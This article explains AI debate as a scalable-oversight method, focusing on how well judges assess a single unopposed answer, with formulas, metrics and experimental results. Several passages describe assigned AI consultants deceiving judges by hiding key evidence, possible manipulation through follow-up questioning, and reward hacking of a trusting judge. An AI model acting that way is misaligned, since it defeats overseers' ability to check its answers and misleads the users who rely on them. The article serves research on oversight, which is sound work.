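# Can a judge trained in AI debate assess an answer that nobody disputes?

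## What does a debate judge do, and what is missing when it reads one answer?

AI debate is a method for scalable oversight, the problem of accurately supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training. The judge's verdict serves as the reward, so each debater learns to make the statements that win, and each gains by exposing flaws in the other's case.

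In the simplest version of debate, both models see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. Once training is over, the exchange can stop as soon as the models have answered, so the user gets an answer that nobody has argued against. Irving and colleagues accept this because they hope training will have made the debaters honest. Their proposal does not depend on whether the judge has become any better at assessing an answer alone.

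### An answer with a hidden flaw

Suppose a tenant wants to leave her flat at the end of March. On 30 January she gives a model her fourteen-page lease and asks whether she still has time to give notice. The model answers yes, because clause 9 requires two months' notice and two months from 30 January is 30 March. A second model disputes this by pointing to clause 22, under which notice starts to run only on the first day of the next calendar quarter. That is 1 April, so she owes rent until the end of May. The tenant reads one sentence of clause 22 and sees that the second model is right. She would probably not have found the clause herself, since clause 9 seemed to settle the matter and does not refer to any other clause.

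Suppose the same tenant, just as careful as before, sees only the first answer. She opens clause 9, finds that it does require two months, checks the dates and sends her notice. Every check she thinks of supports the answer, because the answer leaves out the clause that shows it is wrong.

Debate relies on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find. Irving and colleagues note that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to detect, and they want a second system to point it out. Their central claim is that, for the debaters, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a judge who could not have found the flaw herself can still reach the right verdict, because she only has to recognise it when it is shown to her. They call the claim empirical, meaning that it may hold for only some questions and some judges.

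An analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they demand, makes the opponent's share of the work more exact. Let *H* be a judge who can carry out only quick checks, *q* a question, and *x* an answer together with its supporting evidence. A judge who reads *x* alone can settle questions of the form

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

that is, questions where some *x* passes the check. This is the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. An opponent who may raise any objection *y* extends the judge's reach to

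∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

where the answer has to survive every objection. If the number of turns may grow with the size of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and which most computer scientists believe to be much larger than NP. The judge *H* is no cleverer at the end than at the start. What the opponent takes over is the "for every *y*". In the lease, *y* ranges over the clauses that might defeat the answer, and a tenant without an opponent has to go through them herself. With fourteen pages that is tedious; with a large computer program it may be impossible. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy only. It assumes debaters who play perfectly, and a human judge may misapply even a simple check.

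*AI safety via debate* gives an example in which two debaters advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge might feel sure of Bali when it is proposed, and sure of Alaska after the objection. The debate therefore continues until a debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels able to decide sooner. The reader of an unopposed answer always stops at the opening statement, and a reply might have overturned her confidence in it.

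### What an opponent supplies

Zachary Kenton, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that a debate judge should be better informed because it sees both sides of the argument. That is plausible, but "seeing both sides" includes several things that can occur separately.

One thing missing is evidence for the alternative. The second model showed the tenant clause 22, and it could have done so without seeing the first answer, just by arguing for the end of May.

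Another is a direct comparison. With two incompatible answers before her, the tenant knows that at least one is wrong. Deciding which case is better is often easier than deciding whether a single case is good enough. A habit of believing whatever she reads also does less damage, since it favours both sides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran one of the main experiments on debate between language models, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Khan, the lead author, remarks that he can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument on its own, but can choose only one when shown both.

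The last is rebuttal, a response to what the other side has said. Here the opponent explains why the argument from clause 9 fails. A rebuttal can also protect a correct answer. If clause 22 had applied only to commercial tenants, the first model could have said so, and the tenant would have been right to send her notice.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, devised set-ups that separate the effects of seeing evidence for both answers, comparing the two cases side by side, and reading rebuttals. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores an advocate for each answer in two separate sittings, and the experimenters average the results. Evidence for both answers counts, but the judge never sees the two cases together. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, although neither advocate has seen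 the other's. Full debate also lets the advocates reply to each other, so the difference in accuracy between double consultancy and debate is an estimate of what rebuttal contributes. This distinction also matters in practice, because a second model can supply a rival answer without reading the first one, whereas a rebuttal needs a model that has read the first answer and looked for its weak points.

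### Three kinds of judge

Losing an opponent affects different kinds of judge differently. In everyday use, a human judge reads an assistant's reply and decides whether to act on it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe this as the usual position of an overseer once a model is in service. The person can ask follow-up questions, but the same model answers them, and its answers can influence what the person asks next. People also have prior opinions, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded before presenting any arguments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate made their human judges more accurate but in most settings did not do the same for weaker language models, so results for one kind of judge should not be assumed to hold for another.

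A frozen judge is a model that its operators leave unchanged while they train the models it scores. It usually grades single outputs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a frozen judge. The judge read a mathematics question and one solution, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favourable votes became the reward for the model that wrote the solution. In other runs, the same judge also read objections from a critic, a model that attacks another model's answer instead of proposing its own, and in some of those it read a reply to the objections as well. A frozen judge learns nothing from the debates it reads, so removing the critic only gives it less text to read, and it has no skill from debate training to keep or lose.

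In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. They then froze the classifier and used it as the judge, while two debaters chose which pixels it saw. They did not train the judge alongside the debaters because that would have assumed they knew the right answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

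The third judge is a model whose trainers have the right answers to a set of practice questions and use them to teach it which side of a debate to believe. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason for such training. Its judges had no special preparation, and the researchers suspected that judging a debate was less familiar to them than answering a question directly, since developers commonly choose training methods by scores on question-answering tests. Arnesen and colleagues trained a similar judge, but they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts that people had given, and their material included one-sided transcripts as well as debates.

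In everyday use, a judge trained on debates would also grade single outputs, using whatever it had learned from the debates. It might have learned to recognize flaws, and so check for them without a debater pointing them out. It might equally have learned to tell which of two debaters is winning, which wouldn't help it grade an output that has no opponent.

### Ways of putting one answer before a judge

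An unopposed answer is one that the judge receives without any criticism of it, with or without a supporting argument. Experimenters produce these answers in several ways and compare the results with those from debate or from a judge working alone.

| Set-up | What the judge reads | Who picks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two opposing cases, usually with replies | Usually the experimenter; in some versions a debater |
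| Double consultancy | Two opposing cases by advocates who have not seen each other's | The experimenter |
| Consultancy | One case | The experimenter, who assigns the correct answer half the time |
| Open consultancy | One case | The advocate |
| Bare answer | One answer, with no further argument for it | The model that wrote it |
| Direct question answering | The question, often with answer options | The judge, who answers unaided |

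Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judge questioned a single expert, the consultant, who had a 50 per cent chance of defending the wrong answer. They intended it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. But ordinary assistants do not argue for a falsehood on half of all questions, so the judge's task is harder in consultancy than it usually is.

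In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chooses, so it is never forced to defend a false one. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by keeping only the consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen anyway. These are closer to an assistant's reply, and the remaining errors are the model's own, on questions that may well be harder than average.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, arranged four set-ups as a ladder. At the bottom, the judge model tries to solve the task itself. In the second, it sees the task and a stronger model's answer and rules on whether the answer is correct. They call this "opening-only consultancy", and the table lists it as the bare answer. In the third, the judge sees the answer with a one-sided defence. In the fourth, it sees the answer with a response from a critic,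 who may agree or disagree.

In the consultancies of Michael and colleagues, the judge hears one advocate but still sees both possible answers on the screen. The judges of Elasky and colleagues see only one answer, as the tenant did. A judge who knows the alternative can at least look for reasons to prefer it.

### The QuALITY reading task

Many of the experiments use questions from one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each question has four options and was written by someone who had read the whole text. To find the difficult questions, the researchers gave each one to five people who had 45 seconds, enough to skim the text or search it for a phrase. The questions that most of them got wrong form the HARD subset, which is about half of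 the dataset. When readers had unlimited time, their majority vote was still correct on 89 per cent of a sample of HARD questions.

Debate researchers turn this into a contest by hiding the text from the judge. They keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, give the debaters the full text, and let them quote from it. Michael and colleagues used only science fiction stories, so that judges could not know the answers beforehand. Their interface highlighted genuine quotations, and in each round the debaters could reveal at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story. Khan and colleagues used a tool to check each quotation against the text, and told the judge to trust only those that matched.

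A debate from Arnesen and colleagues shows that a genuine quotation may settle little. The debaters disagree about why a family is travelling together. One says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plan to build up a community and have many children. The other says they are out to make money, and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. Both quotations are real, and either might satisfy a judge who saw nothing else. In the second round, each debater accuses the other of misreading the line it quoted.

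Researchers call this arrangement information asymmetry. It stands in for a future in which models know things that their supervisors do not, but it also makes the opponent a source of evidence, because the QuALITY judge sees only the parts of the story that the advocates provide. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's quotation limit so that a judge in a consultancy could see as much of the story per round as a judge in a debate, but the consultant still chooses every quotation. The tenant had the whole lease and needed only someone to point to the right page. She was more like a judge checking mathematics or code, who can see the full problem and the full answer. If accuracy on QuALITY drops when the opponent is removed, the drop therefore reflects both the loss of evidence that the judge could not otherwise see and the loss of help in examining what was already visible.

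## How is judging without an opponent measured?

Most experiments report accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. Accuracy depends on the judge, but also on the answers she happens to receive. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of those answers that are correct. Let *t* be the share of correct answers that she accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that she accepts, which is her rate of false acceptance. Then

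accuracy = *p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*).

The first product covers the correct answers she accepts, and the second covers the wrong answers she rejects. A measure called Youden's J leaves the base rate out:

*J* = *t* − *f*.

J comes from diagnostic testing, where a good test has to separate the ill from the healthy however common the illness is. J is 1 for a judge who accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones. It is 0 for a judge who accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, for example by accepting everything, accepting nothing or tossing a coin.

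A hypothetical judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers, whether or not an opponent speaks. She accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers when an opponent speaks and 60 per cent when none does. The table compares her with someone who accepts every answer without reading it.

| Base rate | Judge | Accuracy | J | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | With an opponent | 85% | 0.7 | 18% |
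| 50% | Without an opponent | 65% | 0.3 | 40% |
| 50% | Accepts everything | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | With an opponent | 89% | 0.7 | 2.4% |
| 90% | Without an opponent | 85% | 0.3 | 6.9% |
| 90% | Accepts everything | 90% | 0 | 10% |

At either base rate, the judge accepts three times as many of the wrong answers without an opponent as with one. Her accuracy falls by 20 points when half the answers are correct, but only from 89 to 85 per cent when nine in ten are correct, because there are fewer wrong answers for her to accept. That 4-point fall understates how much the opponent helps a user who acts on the accepted answers, since 6.9 per cent of those answers are wrong without an opponent, compared with 2.4 per cent with one.

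In the bottom row, where the base rate is 90 per cent, the person who reads nothing is more accurate than the careful judge who has an opponent to help her.

### Why a consultant defends the wrong answer half the time

Experimenters who use consultancy avoid this problem by fixing the base rate at one half. A judge who simply defers to the consultant is then right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Anything she scores above 50 per cent must come from telling good cases from bad ones. With *p* = 0.5 the formula for accuracy reduces to

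accuracy = (1 + *J*) / 2,

so accuracy and J carry the same information.

The even split also makes accuracy in consultancy comparable with accuracy in debate. In a debate over two answers, exactly one is correct, so a judge who guesses at random also scores 50 per cent on average. Experimenters can therefore subtract one accuracy from the other without correcting for different baselines.

The price is realism, since ordinary assistants choose their own answers.

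### Letting the advocate choose

Roger (2024) proposes a different baseline in *Open consultancy*. He considers a trustworthy but non-expert judge and an expert model that knows more and may be trying to mislead her. As he describes regular consultancy, the expert is assigned a side to argue, the judge estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and the expert receives her estimate as its reward. Open consultancy keeps the reward but lets the expert pick the side. After training, the user takes the expert's chosen side as the final answer, and no judge needs to read anything.

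Roger's argument compares how convincing the judge finds the expert's best case for the correct answer (*c*ᶜ) with how convincing she finds its best case for the incorrect one (*c*ⁱ). If *c*ᶜ is larger, an expert that wants the highest reward will argue for the correct answer, even if it would rather deceive. Regular consultancy also requires *c*ᶜ to be larger, but the judge must also know how convincing a correct case should be, because she sees only one case at a time. In open consultancy, the expert compares the two cases for her before choosing which one to argue.

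He adds three toy models in which open consultancy does better than debate. In one of them, the case for the correct answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument varies a lot in ways the expert cannot predict. This random variation decides nearly every debate, so the judge is right about half the time. In open consultancy, the expert chooses which side to argue and can base that choice only on the averages, so it always chooses the correct answer.

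Another toy model resembles the QuALITY task, except that the judge reads only Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the correct side convinces her completely, while a quotation in any other language leaves her at 50 per cent. The expert does not know that she reads only Spanish. If few of the texts are in Spanish, most debates end in a guess. The open consultant still argues for the correct side every time, in case the judge can follow the text.

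The remaining model concerns long calculations whose result nobody can predict. A debater assigned to a side gains nothing by showing its calculation, since half the time it would refute its own side. An open consultant can do the calculation before choosing its side.

In the first two models, the judge is almost useless on any single question, with a J close to zero, but the trained expert is always right because training averages out the noise in her judgments. Roger's procedure therefore tests the answers that come from training against a judge, rather than her ability to assess a given answer. Experimenters who later adopted the name "open consultancy", including Elasky and colleagues, have mostly scored the judge's verdicts, so a figure reported under that name may refer to either quantity.

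The post also warns that a judge trained with an expert that chooses its own side and is nearly always right may learn to trust it completely. The expert then receives full reward whatever it writes, and its training stops. Roger recommends training the judge on questions with known answers and on consultants assigned to random sides, so that she learns to judge the argument without treating the expert's choice of side as evidence. On this view, the judge should train with consultants who are right half the time, even if the experts she later judges are right much more often.

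### What Michael and Khan objected to

Julian Michael, one of the researchers who introduced consultancy, replied in the comments under Roger's post that a debater can choose its answer too. A model trained through debate would learn to propose the answer it expected to win with, and then defend it against the next most promising one. He argued that the proper comparison is between open consultancy and open debate.

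He also defended the 50/50 split. If a researcher compared debate, in which the judge starts with no idea who is right, with an ordinary assistant known to be 90 per cent accurate, the researcher could score 90 per cent without any supervision by always believing the assistant. Michael wanted to know how much useful information each procedure gives a judge, and he thought this would be easiest to detect if she began with as little as possible. He had never meant 50/50 consultancy as a way to answer questions in practice. He did expect a related problem in real use, where judges would stop paying attention once a model became fairly reliable. One remedy would be to concentrate supervision on the cases where the model errs, which would bring the base rate back towards one half.

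Roger accepted much of this. He had been reading the debate papers as attempts to find the best use for an untrusted expert, and for that purpose the right baseline is the best alternative to debate. But some of the papers are about how to make debate work, and he agreed that a 50/50 consultant is informative there.

Akbir Khan disputed the idea that an argument has a fixed power to convince. He wrote that the same text may persuade a judge more or less depending on whether she reads it alone or beside a rival case. In debate, her confidence in the two answers has to add up to one. Consultancy has no such constraint, so she may find the consultant's arguments for both answers about the square root of 3 convincing. Khan saw no reason to assume that the true case would then be more convincing than the false one (*c*ᶜ > *c*ⁱ). Where the false case is more convincing, open consultancy is worse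 than regular consultancy, because an expert that wants to mislead can pick the false side every time, whereas regular consultancy forces it to argue for the truth on half the questions.

Khan objected to the noise model for a similar reason. It assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change the strength of either, but Khan thinks the purpose of debate is to make that comparison. Roger had already called some of the model's assumptions unrealistic. He replied that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate with very capable models, since the interaction between arguments often matters, but that only experiments could show when and on which tasks. He also conceded that he might have overstated open consultancy's advantage over regular consultancy.

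Khan's objection matters even to someone who prefers the open version as closer to everyday use, because it means experimenters can't infer how a judge will treat a single answer from how she treats the same answer in a debate. They have to measure the two separately. Michael's worry about deference applies to accuracy as a score. Experimenters who report *t* and *f* separately can let the model choose its answers and still detect a judge who only defers, because her *f* will be as high as her *t*.

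Even then, J may change a good deal with the kind of wrong answer, although it does not change with the proportion of wrong answers. In regular consultancy, the experimenter picks the wrong answers, and the model may well be able to identify them as false. In the open version, the wrong answers are the model's own mistakes, and it may argue for them with detailed, sincere-looking reasoning.

### Macro-F1 and the judge that always agreed

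If the model chooses its own answer, the base rate of correct answers is the model's own accuracy. In the preprint by Elasky and colleagues, the stronger models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the tasks on their own, depending on the model and the task. The researchers expected judges to agree more often after hearing a one-sided argument. Because agreeing more often can raise a judge's accuracy when most answers are correct, they used macro-F1 as their main score.

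An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (*t* above). Macro-F1 averages this score with a second F1, calculated the same way for wrong answers and the judge's rejections. A judge who never rejects anything scores zero on the second F1.

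Michael raised a problem with this choice too, in a comment on the post that presented *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). He argued that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly divided, even if they are random. He imagined one random judge who accepts half of all answers and another who accepts 90 per cent, and put their scores at 0.5 and 0.18. If consultancy makes judges agreeable and debate does not, debate could look much better even when neither judge can tell right from wrong. His figure of 0.18 is too low, because the second judge's macro-F1 is about 0.40 when there are equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. But a gap of 0.10 between two judges who are both guessing is still a fault in the measure.

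Elasky and colleagues tested how much of their result the judge's acceptance rate could explain. In one pairing on programming problems, the larger model's solutions were correct 73.7 per cent of the time, and the judge accepted 79.0 per cent of solutions in debate and 86.4 per cent in consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would have scored 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 0.01, whereas the real judges' scores differed by 0.14. The researchers also recalculated their comparisons with J, which is zero for every random judge, and reported that debate's advantage remained significant wherever they had claimed one.

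Their reply also shows how much accuracy can understate a difference. On the same programming problems, debate raised accuracy by 7.6 points but raised balanced accuracy, the average of *t* and 1 − *f*, by 14.3. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled so that guessing scores 50 per cent instead of 0, so the gain in J was twice as large, at 28.6 points.

The authors explained why they had not relied on accuracy by citing a judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that agreed with the consultant every time. Its accuracy was 60.8 per cent, because the consultant was right that often, and its macro-F1 was 0.378. Both numbers follow from the formulas for a judge that accepts everything, and its J would be exactly zero. But the example is doubtful as evidence of how this judge usually behaves, because the results table in the same post gives the pairing a macro-F1 of 0.615 under consultancy, which a judge that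 always agreed could not have reached. The example may come from a different run.

The exchange led the authors to a paper that makes the general case for J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, studied model judges that estimate how often other models do something, such as pass a task or break a safety rule. Suppose that the true rates for two models differ by Δ*x*. The difference that the judge reports will be

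Δ*y* = (*t* − *f*)·Δ*x* = *J*·Δ*x*.

If an assistant improves from 60 to 80 per cent correct, the hypothetical judge will record a gain of 14 points with an opponent (J = 0.7) and 6 points without one (J = 0.3). A developer who relied on the unopposed judge to compare two versions of an assistant could easily mistake that improvement for noise.

In an example from Collot and colleagues, two real judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B had higher accuracy (90 per cent against 85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but A had a higher J (0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, which is right for their purpose of comparing models, but an organisation that had to pay someone to investigate every alarm might prefer B.

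Like accuracy, macro-F1 depends on the base rate of correct answers, though less strongly. In the invented example, removing the opponent lowers macro-F1 from 0.85 to 0.63 when half the answers are correct, but only from 0.76 to 0.63 when nine in ten are. In simulations by Collot and colleagues, balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for macro-F1 and 67.5 per cent for accuracy.

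In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the truth. It too is zero for a judge who guesses, and they preferred it to accuracy because an uneven mix of correct and wrong answers distorts it less. The mix still has some effect. The invented judge's coefficient drops from 0.70 to 0.35 at the lower base rate and from 0.56 to 0.27 at the higher one. This matters somewhat in training, because the base rate shifts as the model's answers improve or deteriorate from week to week. Still, the coefficient roughly halves in both cases, so the damage would be hard to overlook.

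### Comparing the rewards for truth and for falsehood

All of these measures ask whether the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, ask instead whether a model would do better with her by telling the truth. Their agent score difference, or ASD, requires two runs of each question. In one the agent argues for the true answer and the judge gives that answer a probability *p*ᵀ. In the other it argues for the false answer, to which she gives a probability *p*ᶠ. Then

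ASD = log *p*ᵀ − log *p*ᶠ.

A judge who believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6 produces an ASD of about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. They do add up to one in a debate where both sides write at the same time, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is honest. In such debates, ASD measures the same thing as the judge's own score.

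They argue against using judge accuracy as the measure, starting with a procedure they call OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, chose the correct side in over 90 per cent of the school mathematics problems they tried. OpenTrust would therefore be more accurate than most procedures with a weak judge, although it involves no oversight. Its ASD is zero because the judge believes a lying agent as firmly as a truthful one.

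They also object to both of the usual comparisons. A judge who answers alone is a weak baseline because she has less information than one who has read a debate. If debate beats regular consultancy, the other baseline, that may only be because hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time, a point they credit to the 2024 paper by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues. ASD needs no assumption about how often the agent lies, because it scores the lie and the truth separately.

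In a small trial, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school mathematics problems, several agents and one judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They replaced the logarithms with a bounded score, on which ASD cannot exceed 2. ASD was about 1.4 for debate, 1.24 when the judge heard no arguments, and 1.23 when it read a single one-sided argument, so reading the argument did not make honesty more rewarding. When the judge could question the lone advocate, ASD fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. The researchers suspect that the conversation gave the advocate more chances to manipulate the judge. Because the trial used one small judge model and 100 easy problems, it is little more than a reason to test follow-up questions properly. The judge also saw both possible answers, unlike a user who receives a single reply.

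ASD and J both subtract the judge's response to a falsehood from her response to the truth, but J uses her verdicts while ASD uses her stated confidence. They differ more in where the falsehoods come from. For ASD, the experimenter tells a model to lie, so the result depends on how well the model lies. Many of the wrong answers that assistants give are honest mistakes, and ASD does not directly measure how a judge handles those.

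### Which measure fits everyday use?

A person with one answer in front of her wants to know how likely it is to be wrong if she accepts it. That probability is

(1 − *p*)·*f* / (*p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*),

which gave the last column of the table. It depends on the base rate, and rightly so, because a careless reader comes to less harm with a reliable assistant. But the base rate differs from task to task. At 60 per cent, about what the stronger models of Elasky and colleagues managed on logic puzzles, 31 per cent of the answers that the invented judge accepts without an opponent would be wrong, against 7 per cent at a base rate of 90. No single experiment can supply a figure that holds for both. It can supply *t* and *f*, and readers can add the base rate of their own task.

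J is the best single number for comparing judges across experiments, but it hides the balance between false acceptances and false rejections, which matters to users. A judge with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6 has the same J as one with *t* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.1, but the second would reject most correct answers as well as most wrong ones. Someone checking a drug dose might accept that, but someone looking for a restaurant would not. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptance does more harm in training than false rejection, because it rewards flawed reasoning, while a false rejection only withholds a deserved reward.

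The best match to everyday use is therefore to report *t* and *f* separately for answers that the assistant chose itself and that the judge reads without seeing any criticism of them. The one-sided conditions of Kenton and colleagues and of Elasky and colleagues come close to this. Regular consultancy on QuALITY is further away because sides are assigned and the judge can see the rival answer.

An accurate assistant makes few mistakes, so estimating *f* takes many answers. If 90 per cent of 1,000 answers are correct, only 100 wrong ones are left, and an estimate of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Experimenters can do what Michael suggested for supervision and collect the assistant's own mistakes until they make up half of the test, then apply the real base rate. The calculation is sound, but the judge may notice the extra mistakes. Someone who has just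 caught several wrong answers in a row will probably read the next one more suspiciously than a user whose assistant has been right all week, which would make *f* lower in the experiment than in ordinary use.

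## How much accuracy do judges lose when the opponent is removed?

In the three main experiments with human judges, judges were less accurate, by about ten percentage points, when they heard one advocate instead of a debate. The advocate argued for a wrong answer in about half of the sessions, so the loss is equivalent to about 0.2 on Youden's J. Nearly all of the loss comes from judges accepting wrong answers. Without an opponent, they accept many more of these and slightly more of the correct answers.

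For model judges, the loss depends more on the task. Debate helps them most when they cannot see the text a question is about. When they can see the whole problem, they often do as well answering it themselves as they do judging a debate.

### Judging a story from quotations

Debate did not make judges significantly more accurate in the first experiments, according to Kenton and colleagues, who reviewed the work in their 2024 paper. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* in 2022, and then a second study with two turns. In both studies, people wrote and judged the arguments, using questions from QuALITY. The debates were short, but that may not explain the result, because accuracy did not change significantly when Kenton and colleagues cut debates between models from three rounds to one.

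A year later, Michael and colleagues did find a benefit from debate. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, to act as judges, debaters and consultants. The judge could question the advocates and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about once in 25 such experiments if the formats were equally good). The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous. The comparison was not fully controlled, because debates began in February 2023 and consultancies in June, and some participants changed in between.

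Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time, while the wrong side won 16 per cent of debates. If half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, as intended, judges must have accepted about 88 per cent of the correct answers in consultancy, slightly more than the 84 per cent in debate.

Consultancy judges saw more of the story than debate judges but were right less often, because a consultant with the wrong answer left out the passages that counted against it. A consultant revealed an average of 402 characters of the story per round, compared with 362 for two debaters together, and consultancies lasted four rounds while debates lasted 2.7. By the end, a consultancy judge had seen 5.8 per cent of the story and a debate judge 3.5 per cent.

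Michael and colleagues read the sessions in which the judge got the answer wrong, about 25 in each format. In 52 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant. A few judges did get it by persistent questioning, but the researchers expect this to become harder when there is more material to hide it in. Debates failed for other reasons. In 46 per cent of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked a good argument or quotation, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply.

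The researchers also scored judges on their stated confidence. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability *p* scored log₂ *p*, minus 0.05 for every extra round she requested. Answering 50 per cent without requesting any extra rounds would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds lowered the consultancy average by at most 0.2, so even without it the consultancy judges would have scored slightly worse than someone who always answered 50 per cent. They chose the right answer three times in four, but they were too confident when they were wrong.

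When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates in another 163 sessions, judges lost no accuracy without an opponent. They were right in 78 per cent of the debates and 80 per cent of the consultancies. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were easy to spot and its honest ones left judges in doubt. It also quoted less than half as much as the human advocates and often repeated itself. An opponent adds little when the advocate's own arguments show that it is lying, so the loss should grow as advocates become more skilled.

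Khan and colleagues tested this with stronger advocates by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using a model to select the most persuasive. In the final test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right in 88 per cent of debates and 78 per cent of consultancies. On a separate set of questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time, so even a single advocate seems to have helped. Judges were more accurate with debate whether they questioned the advocates themselves or read a finished transcript. When the researchers replaced GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models, judges could more easily tell when a consultant was arguing for the wrong answer.

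The mistakes resembled those in the earlier study. In 74 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a consultant with the wrong answer. In 14 per cent, the judge accepted the consultant's answer although it had offered no plausible evidence. Judges also differed much more when the consultant was wrong than when it was right. Some people are evidently better than others at resisting a false argument that nobody has challenged, which is some reason to think the skill might be teachable.

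Acting only on verdicts that the judge feels sure of works fairly well for debate, but it does not make up for the missing opponent. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts with less than 75 per cent confidence, they kept 65 per cent of the questions, and the judges were right on 94 per cent of those. Judges were still more accurate in debate than in consultancy at every confidence threshold.

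### Claims that people already have opinions about

A judge who has never read the story a debate is about has no reason to prefer either answer. In 91 per cent of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge started out 45 to 55 per cent confident in each answer. People who ask an assistant about vaccines or diets, by contrast, usually already have an opinion.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream opinions about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The study used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, all played by GPT-4o. There were 448 sessions in each format. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent in debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a consultant.

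The average combines a large gain in accuracy when the consultant was right with a large loss when it was wrong. From the researchers' counts, judges were right in 84 per cent of the sessions where the consultant was right and 37 per cent of those where it was wrong. They therefore accepted 63 per cent of wrong answers in consultancy, compared with 30 per cent in debate.

The clearest test of the judges' own discernment came when the consultant contradicted their first verdict. Judges switched to the correct answer in 62 of 83 judgments (75 per cent) when the consultant was right, and abandoned a correct answer in 71 of 140 (51 per cent) when it was wrong. They could therefore tell good arguments from bad to some extent, but a wrong consultant still talked them out of a correct view about half the time. Overall, judges gave way in 60 per cent of the sessions where the consultant disagreed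 with them, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance.

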